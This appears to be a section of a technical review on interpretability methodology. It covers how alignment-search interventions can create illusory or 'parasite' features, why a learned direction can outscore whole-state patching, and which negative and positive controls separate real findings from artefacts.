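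On the "he" or "she" task, patched states that succeeded through a planted route tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded genuinely, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the planted route. Distance from natural states is therefore not a reliable way to detect the wrong route, since a patched state can look normal where the experimenter changes it and still have abnormal effects later in the network.

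Liu and Chen also looked for wrong routes in unmodified models. They kept the activity of later units within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside this range.

This result is reassuring only about routes the test can detect. In the models with planted routes, the same test caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong route when individual units left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

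Some suspicious cases did appear in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. When DAS could not use the most obvious directions, about 30% of its few remaining successes on verb number depended on activity outside the normal range. This model had no planted route to switch off, so the experiment couldn't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism.

### Parasite features

A hidden route can exist without any silent unit. In the thought experiment from the preprint *Parasite Features*, for example, the diagonal combined an inert gender neuron with the direction the model uses to choose between "is" and "are".

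Sutter and colleagues define parasite features using two kinds of direction. A discriminative direction separates the network's states by some property of the input. States with the property have a coordinate above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along this direction, and all others have a coordinate below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$. A steering direction controls an output, so the network gives one answer when the coordinate along it is above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and the other when it is below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move states along a steering direction, even though the two directions are causally independent in the network.

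This definition uses "causally independent" informally, but Sutter and colleagues offer two signs of it. One is that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and the number of its verb are. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction leaves the threshold on the steering direction unchanged.

They prove that an invertible linear map can link the two directions if the states are separated clearly enough. To see what this requires, suppose that the directions are perpendicular and that the map multiplies any difference along the discriminative direction by $\alpha$ before adding it to the steering coordinate. If source and base differ in the property, their coordinates differ by at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$. The resulting shift has to carry even the most extreme state, at a distance $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ from zero, past the opposite threshold:

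$$2\alpha\,\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}.$$

If source and base share the property, their coordinates may still differ by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$. This shift must not carry any state across a threshold, so it has to be smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, the distance from a threshold to the nearest state:

$$\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

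Both requirements hold for any factor in the range

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < \alpha < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

The theorem's condition is that this range is not empty. For example, suppose the gender coordinates range in size from just above 1 to 1.1, the number coordinates range from 0.5 to 0.6, and the steering threshold is 0.3. The lower limit is then 0.9/2 = 0.45 and the upper limit is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so any factor between them works. The condition does not require the network itself to connect gender with number.

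Rotations allow less freedom, but Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for them under stricter assumptions. Copying along a single unit vector can transfer at most half of a difference in one direction to a perpendicular direction, whereas a general linear map can amplify the difference.

### Verbs that follow gender, and a doubtful carry

To test this in a real model, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia-1b and sentences with singular subjects. They trained alignment maps for an absurd algorithm that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Each map rotated the state and then applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates. On new sentences, copying one of these coordinates made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

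They then moved states to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates. The original sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. For ordinary agreement, where the verb matches the subject in number, these two directions were not perpendicular, and each sentence already lay in the region of its own verb.

An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the absurd algorithm, because the model prefers "is" after "the woman" and the algorithm requires "are". But a parasite feature can also accompany correct answers, and then this test wouldn't expose it.

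Sutter and colleagues found an example in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of their two-digit addition problems. The candidate algorithm stores whether the last digits add up to more than 9, in which case it carries a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should therefore change 91 to 81.

A benchmark had listed this variable as a plausible part of the model's algorithm, but rotations had failed to find it. The slightly more flexible maps found a feature that changed the answers as predicted. But the plane had the same perpendicular pattern as in the gender task, and removing both dimensions from the model's state reduced its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model might have compensated. Sutter and colleagues could also use the distinction between carry and no carry to shift answers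 by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do. This intervention is therefore poor evidence that Llama computes a carry, though it might compute one and store it in some other form.

### What these cases share

Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features. We can see the connection by writing out what a copy along a diagonal does. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors, $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and $d$ the difference between the source state and the base state. The copy adds

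$$\tfrac12\big[(a\cdot d)\,a + (b\cdot d)\,b + (a\cdot d)\,b + (b\cdot d)\,a\big].$$

The terms $(a\cdot d)\,a$ and $(b\cdot d)\,b$ change each coordinate according to its own difference. The other two terms change each coordinate according to the difference in the other. In the three-unit network, they link a disconnected unit to a dormant one. In the agreement task, they link gender to number. Neither link occurs in an ordinary run.

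The example with classes A and B needs no such transfer, since adding the average difference is enough to create a state that no input produces, and an otherwise silent unit responds to it. Intervening on a parasite feature may not create such an unusual state. Its steering direction can be one that the model uses all the time, so copying from a sentence about a woman may produce a state much like that of a sentence with a plural subject. Such states are common in normal use, but the subject's gender would never have produced one without the intervention.

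## Why can part of a state appear to have more effect than the whole?

Copying one learned direction from a source run into a base run often changes the output more than copying the whole state does, even though it transfers less. Researchers often treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that the part they copied carries the concept.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for sentiment in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They copied the state's component along a direction from one run into another and measured how far the model's preference between a positive and a negative word moved, where 0% means no change and 100% means the preference matched its value in the run copied from. The learned direction scored 109.8%, whereas copying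 the whole state at every position of a layer scores exactly 100%, because everything the model does afterwards depends only on those states.

The gap is larger on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the base sentence starts "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source sentence starts "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction to copy, and DAS had the largest effect. The published scores for DAS are a median of two to three times those for whole-state patching.

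CausalGym measures effects in log odds. Suppose the model gives odds of 20 to 1 for "is" over "are" after the base sentence, and 20 to 1 for "are" over "is" after the source sentence. The log odds of "are" then rise from −3 to 3, an effect of 6. A direction with twice that effect raises them to 9, or odds of about 8,100 to 1, far higher than the 20 to 1 the model gives after the source sentence with its plural subject.

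### When the rest of the state pulls back

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain such results in their preprint with a first-order approximation, which treats the output as if it responded to changes in the state along a straight line. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state. Let $w$ be the gradient, which says how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For a state with two coordinates, the effect of copying all of it is approximately

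$$w\cdot\Delta = w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2.$$

Suppose the gradient is (1, −1) and the state changes by (3, 2):

| What we copy | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole state | (3, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| First coordinate | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 2) | −2 |

The first coordinate has three times the effect of the whole because the second partly cancels it. For any division of the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remainder has a negative effect.

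For a direction $d$ of length 1, the effect is

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to movement along $d$, and the second is how much of the difference between the runs lies along $d$. In the example, the effect can take any value from about −2.05 to 3.05. Copying along the direction of $\Delta$ itself gives 1, the same as the whole state, and so does copying along the gradient. The direction halfway between them has the largest effect:

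$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt2\,\sqrt{13}\big) \approx 3.05.$$

In this example, the source input changes a second coordinate that works against the first. But part of a state can also have more effect than the whole without an opposing signal. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the state changes by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1), so the whole effect is 1. Copying only the part of the change along the direction halfway between these vectors gives an effect of 1.21. This copy moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although the two inputs don't differ there. The remainder has a negative effect only because it would move that coordinate back. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

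### What the training rewards

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the altered model gives to the source's answer. This loss keeps falling as that probability rises, even after it exceeds the probability the model gave in the source run.

In the first example, suppose there are only two possible answers and the log odds of the source's answer are −0.5 in the base run. Copying the whole state raises them to 0.5, a probability of 62%. Copying only the first coordinate raises them to 2.5, or 92%, so cross-entropy is lower for the first coordinate. The squared error $(e(d)-1)^2$ would instead be lowest for a direction with an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole state.

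Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They intervened on the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, and they call this effect the total effect, $T$. They then trained DAS from the same random starting directions, changing only the objective.

With cross-entropy, the median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. Its effect exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a direction had been found whose effect could exceed $T$. With a squared error aimed at $T$, its effect was typically within a few percent of $T$. The networks, inputs and starting points were the same, so this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess.

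Most of the exceptions also fit this explanation. Of the 28 cases where cross-entropy didn't exceed $T$, 27 used sentences from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026). The base sentence's expected answer was always "ever", but the models typically gave that word a probability below 1%. Making an already improbable word less probable barely reduces cross-entropy, so DAS fell well short of the possible effect.

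DAS may have a larger effect than the whole state because it leaves out a real signal that opposes the concept. The noun could supply such a signal in CausalGym's agreement tasks, which may change "senators" to "minister", changing both the number and the noun. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore made pairs that differed only in number. The median effect of DAS was still between 1.20 and 2.14 times $T$, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the cause in these tasks, but other opposing signals remain possible.

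Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess either. A direction that pushes the output too far regardless of the name will also do so for names that weren't used in training. On new templates for the sentence task with Mary and John, cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested.

The size of the possible excess can also be predicted from the angle between the gradient and the change in the state. This angle is about 79° in the example with gradient (1, −1), and Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7° in real tasks with two possible answers. They could use it to predict the largest effect of any single direction before training DAS, with a typical error of 2–6% in thirteen of the models. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits how large its final scores can become.

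### The excess inside the network

Earlier in the network, a single position usually supplies only part of the total effect, so one has to measure the effect $G$ of copying the whole state there. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured $G$ at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence in six models with at most one billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them (about 90%). Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on three tasks, which is too few to test the pattern statistically.

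Here too, the effect of DAS followed its training target. Training with a squared error aimed at $T$ produced effects above $G$, because it trained DAS to reproduce the effect of the whole input from one position. Aiming the squared error at $G$ instead produced effects close to $G$.

One example is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should complete with "great". The source is a negative version that should be completed with "terrible". At the verb in layer 10 of a small Qwen model, copying the whole state from the source has an effect of only 0.09 times $T$, but copying only the learned direction has an effect of 0.86 times $T$.

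Most of this difference depends on attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the effect of the direction fell to 0.09. The direction had worked mainly by changing how strongly later positions attended to other positions. Across all the locations, fixing attention in this way reduced the summed effect of whole-state patching by 10% and the summed excess of DAS by 58%.

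At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. This pattern resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$.

### The published results again

The 109.8% score for sentiment is weaker evidence of an effect above 100% than it seems. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with the original code, the direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so neither result is reliably above 100%. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but scored it at every position, so the training did not optimize the effect that the score measures.

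The CausalGym result is stronger, although Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the benchmark's code. The code swapped the positions of the base and source words, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at all nine published model sizes. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and repeated the 19 affected tasks with the five smallest models, and DAS still had a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times the effect of patching the whole state.

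The correction also raised the median effect of another method from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state effect to 0.96–0.98. This method uses the difference between the average states of two classes, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. The theory predicts this increase because the method finds the direction in which the state changes without using the output. Arora and colleagues had already suspected that much of DAS's advantage came from its access to the model's outputs during training.

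### Why accuracy can hide the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only whether the altered model gives the expected answer. If copying the whole state raises the log odds of "are" to 3 and copying a direction raises them to 9, both count as one success. Once copying the whole state succeeds on every pair, copying the direction can't score higher, however much it changes the output.

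IIA can still show the excess when whole-state patching sometimes fails. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "is" after one plural subject. Copying the whole state reproduces that mistake, but copying only a direction with a stronger effect may correct it. Patching the direction then scores higher than patching the whole state because it produces an answer that the model doesn't produce on its own.

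Both situations occurred in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments. Just before the output, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 cases. In 555 of these, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching, and in 317 both were perfectly accurate. High IIA, which Wu and colleagues rely on in their reply about interpretability illusions, can therefore occur with or without a large excess over the total effect.

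### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same location:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state, with its uncertainty. Do this for the location alone and for what it adds when one also copies one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever is larger on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
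3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend fixing the attention weights in every case, to see how much of the learned effect depends on them. For the movie review, the check gives these results, in multiples of $T$:

| Location | Learned direction | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned direction with attention fixed |
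| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | not meaningful | 0.006 |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Excess can also arise without attention. No position attends to the state in the last row, so the excess there comes from the geometry.

### Is the whole state the right reference?

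Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. But it measures a net effect, in which the effects of the parts may offset each other. In the example with gradient (1, −1), the first coordinate might carry the subject's number and the second might carry a separate signal that opposes it. An effect of 3 would then correctly measure the first coordinate's contribution. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state and still carry information. For example, Makelov and colleagues' checks supported the residual-stream direction for the order of the names, although it had a larger effect than the whole stream.

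The reference can also underestimate a location's effect when the network has backups. Suppose three nodes each copy the input, and the output is 1 if any of them is 1. When the input is 1, replacing the value in one or two nodes with 0 leaves the output at 1, so the check gives a reference of zero for each node. Replacing all three values would change the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check misses effects that require three or more parts of the sentence together.

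A ratio of 1 does not show that a direction is genuine either. In the three-unit network from the dispute over illusions, copying along the misleading direction has the same effect as copying all three units. Because the check measures only the size of an effect, it can miss a normal-sized effect produced by the wrong route.

The comparison also requires pairs of inputs for which the expected answer is the source's own. In hierarchical equality, copying the left equality should sometimes produce an answer that neither input gives by itself. Copying a layer's whole state can't do this, so for those pairs the algorithm predicts that the part will have more effect than the whole.

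The first-order approximation is a smaller concern. Just before the output, the predicted whole effect was typically within 4% of the measured one. Inside the network, the effects of trained directions exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 locations, so the theory doesn't reliably limit them. But the three-step check compares measured effects, so it doesn't use the approximation.

### Matching the source's probabilities

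Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose another objective for DAS in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*. They train the altered model to reproduce the probabilities that the source run gives to all possible next words, which penalises excessive confidence. Using this objective just before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$, depending on the model.

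The new objective removed less of the problem inside the network. Patching the whole state had no reliable positive effect at 4,630 locations. Training with the new objective still found directions that changed the output at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The new objective's target is the output of the full source run, even if the location contributes nothing to that output.

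Training a direction to match the effect of the whole state at each location avoids this problem, but the match is then no longer evidence that the direction carries the intended variable, because training tends to produce a match whether or not it does.

Steering adds a vector to the state instead of copying from another run. The experimenter can choose the vector's length, so steering needs a different comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a preprint, reports steering vectors in a Llama model that were about 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the model's activations. When the experimenters shortened the average steering vector to that natural length, its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

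## Which controls separate a finding from an artefact?

Comparing a learned direction with whole-state patching checks the size of the direction's effect, but not whether the same method would find a direction even if the claimed mechanism were absent. To test that, researchers need a negative control, which repeats the analysis where they know the mechanism is absent, such as in a null model with random weights. The analysis should find nothing there. A positive control repeats the analysis where they know the mechanism is present, to check that the method can detect it.

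### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. In 2018 researchers had many methods for making these maps and often judged a method by whether its maps looked sensible.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports two controls. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change in both cases.

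Gradient maps changed when layers were given random weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which makes it easy to miss how their maps change when the weights are randomised. Suppose an image has a black pixel with value 0 and a white pixel with value 1. If the trained network's gradient is (0.7, −0.4), the map is (0, −0.4). If a random network's gradient is (−0.2, 0.6), the map is (0, 0.6). Both maps highlight only the white pixel, because the black one gives 0 whatever the weights are. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, these maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised,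 although the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

The result of such a control also depends on the images. In a picture of a single object, a correct map and an edge detector may highlight similar pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One network was trained to classify the digit in an image and another to classify the shape, so a good map should highlight different objects for the two networks. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test. Guided backpropagation's earlier failure therefore doesn't show that its maps never depend on what the network has learned.

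### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well because the network's states contain the property it predicts, or because the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these with a second task that has random answers. The real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it in all sentences. "Run" might always count as an adverb, for example. No linguistic knowledge helps with this, so the probe has to memorise the labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

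$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Here are their results for ELMo, an early language model, in percent. The last row is for an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors as input.

| States | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
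| Second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. The last two rows show why one control is often not enough. A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network, but this doesn't show that training added nothing, because random labels are harder to learn from the second layer. This is probably because individual words are harder to identify there. A probe on the untrained network can get further by recognising individual words.

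*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random labels. This doubt seems justified, because a network's states usually reveal which word they came from, and the word is enough to look up the label.

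A control is most useful when it keeps the shortcut the researcher suspects and removes everything else. In the preprint *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any link between success and the rest of the state.

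The preprint scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they must detect something besides position.

### A neuron with three meanings

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were all about the meaning of a song. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and started with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who used only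 one of these datasets would have reached a clear but wrong account of the neuron.

To find out how common this is, they showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how the sentences were chosen. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's states, or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
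| --- | --- |
| 25 neurons | 80% |
| 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random draws | 14% |

Random directions seemed to represent concepts just as well as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Comparing the neurons only with random sentences would not have shown this. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns by the geometry of BERT's states. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction will often share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction have different topics in different datasets.

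Some directions may still represent the same concept in every dataset. In the Quora data, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as another neuron's activation rose. Such a trend would have to be checked on other datasets, and it is best to write down the proposed meaning before looking at them.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes. If an analyst tests 10,000 of them and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass.

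*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem. Its equivalent of the salmon is BERT with random weights. The researchers gave this network 300 film reviews, averaged its states over the words of each review, and searched every layer for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper collects similar reports for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuits and alignment maps.

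The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which they expect would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy can remain far above chance after any such correction. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the probe can still detect words like "awful".

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

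| Failure | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | A few of many correlations pass by luck | Corrections, more data, reporting uncertainty |
| Misspecification | No linear map fits a variable that the network stores in a curved form | Reporting how badly the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible circuits fit equally well | More varied interventions, or fewer admissible explanations |
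| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe finds a property, and the researcher reports that the network computes it | Null models, in many cases |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, and comparing a result with a random network does little to address it. In the XOR experiments of Méloux and colleagues, 159 mappings fit a network perfectly, and all of them may score above the random-network baseline.

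### A p-value from random networks

To test whether a score is better than a random network could achieve, the paper proposes to run the whole analysis on $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as large as the observed score}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a probe finds sentiment in a trained network with 80% accuracy, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks reach at least 80%. Then $p = (1+3)/(100+1) \approx 0.040$. If probes on 30 of the random networks had reached 80%, $p$ would be 31/101, or about 0.31, even though 80% is far above guessing.

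The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained network among the candidates. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so its chance of being among the top four would be 4/101. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05.

However, this applies to a single test. BERT has twelve layers, and a researcher who tests each one gets twelve chances to pass by luck. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which gives 1/240, or about 0.004. Reaching this takes at least 239 random networks, since the smallest p-value that 239 networks can give is 1/240.

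The test covered three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, though the later layers came closer to doing so. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

The test measures only the information added by training, so the other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the word vectors that enter the network, and it survives a pass through random layers. Training may also have added something even when the p-value is above 0.05, because a larger sample might reveal a difference.

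The third task shows how the choice of null model changes what is tested. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the states of a small Pythia model. This time the null model kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Probe performance on the last trained layers was far above the null, so the trained layers preserve or add geographical information that random ones lose. A comparison with fully random networks could not have shown this, because those networks would also have lacked the trained word vectors.

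Other null models suit other claims. Rotating a layer's states at random takes very little compute. The rotation mixes the units, so it can test whether *individual* units carry a concept better than arbitrary directions do. It can't test whether a state contains some information, because a linear probe can learn the rotated directions.

### An untrained network that did as well

The preprint *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied a network that designs molecules from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Linear probes trained on the network's states for 32,054 molecules predicted molecular size almost perfectly and explained 59% of the variance in drug-likeness, a combined score of how much a molecule resembles a typical drug.

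The probes also passed the shuffled-label control. With shuffled labels, AUROC for properties such as whether a molecule contains a halogen fell to chance (0.49 to 0.52), so the probes weren't memorising. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a large gap between real-label and shuffled-label performance to mean that the representation encodes the property. That may be true here, but the control doesn't show whether the network learned to encode it.

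A S and colleagues then ran the same probes on an untrained network with the same architecture. The probes explained 0.581 of the variance in drug-likeness, compared with 0.586 for the trained network. Training increased the variance explained by no more than 0.036 for any property, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size. All these properties follow directly from a molecule's structure, which the network receives as input in a chemically informative form. A linear model that used standard chemical descriptors and no network reached 0.61 for drug-likeness.

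The comparison used only one untrained network, which is enough to show that these scores don't require training. It would be too few to show that a trained network is better, since with $B = 1$ the p-value can't fall below 0.5. The trained network designs good molecules and the untrained one can't, so it did learn something, but the probes don't measure it.

### An untrained network that found almost nothing

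Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, got the opposite result with language models. Their preprint claims that one can find concepts in the individual dimensions of a model's states by looking only at whether each number is positive or negative. Suppose a dimension is positive for 90% of animal words and for 20% of all other words. Its score for "animal" is then

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 - 0.2}{2} = 0.85.$$

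A concept counts as found if its best dimension scores at least 0.75. The search covered 175 concepts, each with 50 example words, and was repeated on models with random weights as a control. Some concepts drop out for Mistral because of how it splits words into pieces.

| Model | Concepts found, trained | Concepts found, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
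| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 |

Nalagatla and colleagues also used the method to search for concepts without example words. With 200 starting words per random model, it found a single "concept" in all three, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

A second control measured how high the best of thousands of dimensions can score by chance. It kept the trained models but replaced each concept's words with 50 random words. For 95% of these random sets, the best dimension scored no more than about 0.65, so 0.5 would have been too low a baseline for chance. The random models scored about the same on the real concepts, averaging between 0.60 and 0.68.

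The two studies probably differ because their networks receive different kinds of input. A molecule's structure determines its size, but the number that identifies a word in a language model's vocabulary doesn't indicate whether the word names an animal, so the model has to learn that. This makes the random network a meaningful comparison for word concepts, although the language study used only one random version of each model.

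The control does not show where in the trained models these concepts are represented. In Gemma and Qwen, the method also found all 175 concepts in the word vectors before any layer had processed them. To attribute the concepts to the later layers, one would have to keep the trained word vectors and randomise the rest of the model, as in the test with place names.

### What each control rules out

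Nalagatla and colleagues also used a control for interventions. They pushed an image classifier's internal states in the direction given by the signs of its output weights for a class, and the network chose that class every time. When they shuffled the signs, which keeps the push the same size, the network never chose that class. An intervention needs this comparison because a large enough push can disrupt almost any network. But the unshuffled direction might still work through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

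Positive controls are rarer because they require a network whose mechanism is known. Researchers can build such a network by hand or compile it from a program, as with two of the networks in Shi and colleagues' circuit tests. They can also design the training task so that only one object in the image matters, or plant the mechanism in an existing network. Liu and Chen planted hidden routes this way to find out which kinds of route their detection test misses.

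| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanations it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | The architecture, the input format or the method produces the result without training | The network learned the information but doesn't use it; the network uses a different algorithm |
| Shuffled labels | The probe or search can fit any labels | An untrained network would do as well; the probe detects a correlated property |
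| Random direction of matched size | Any direction, or any push of this size, has the same effect | The chosen direction opens an unused route; it carries a correlated concept |
| Held-out dataset | The pattern exists only in the first dataset | Both datasets contain the same correlation; the method makes the same error on both |
| Planted mechanism | The method can't detect this kind of mechanism | Natural mechanisms differ from planted ones; the method also reports mechanisms that don't exist |

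### Why a random network is a weak rival for an algorithm

A random network can't do the task. If an analysis scores higher on the trained network than on a random one, this shows that training made a difference, which we already knew from the trained network's answers, and that the analysis responds to this difference. The claim that the network implements a particular algorithm is much stronger, and needs evidence that favours that algorithm over others that would also solve the task.

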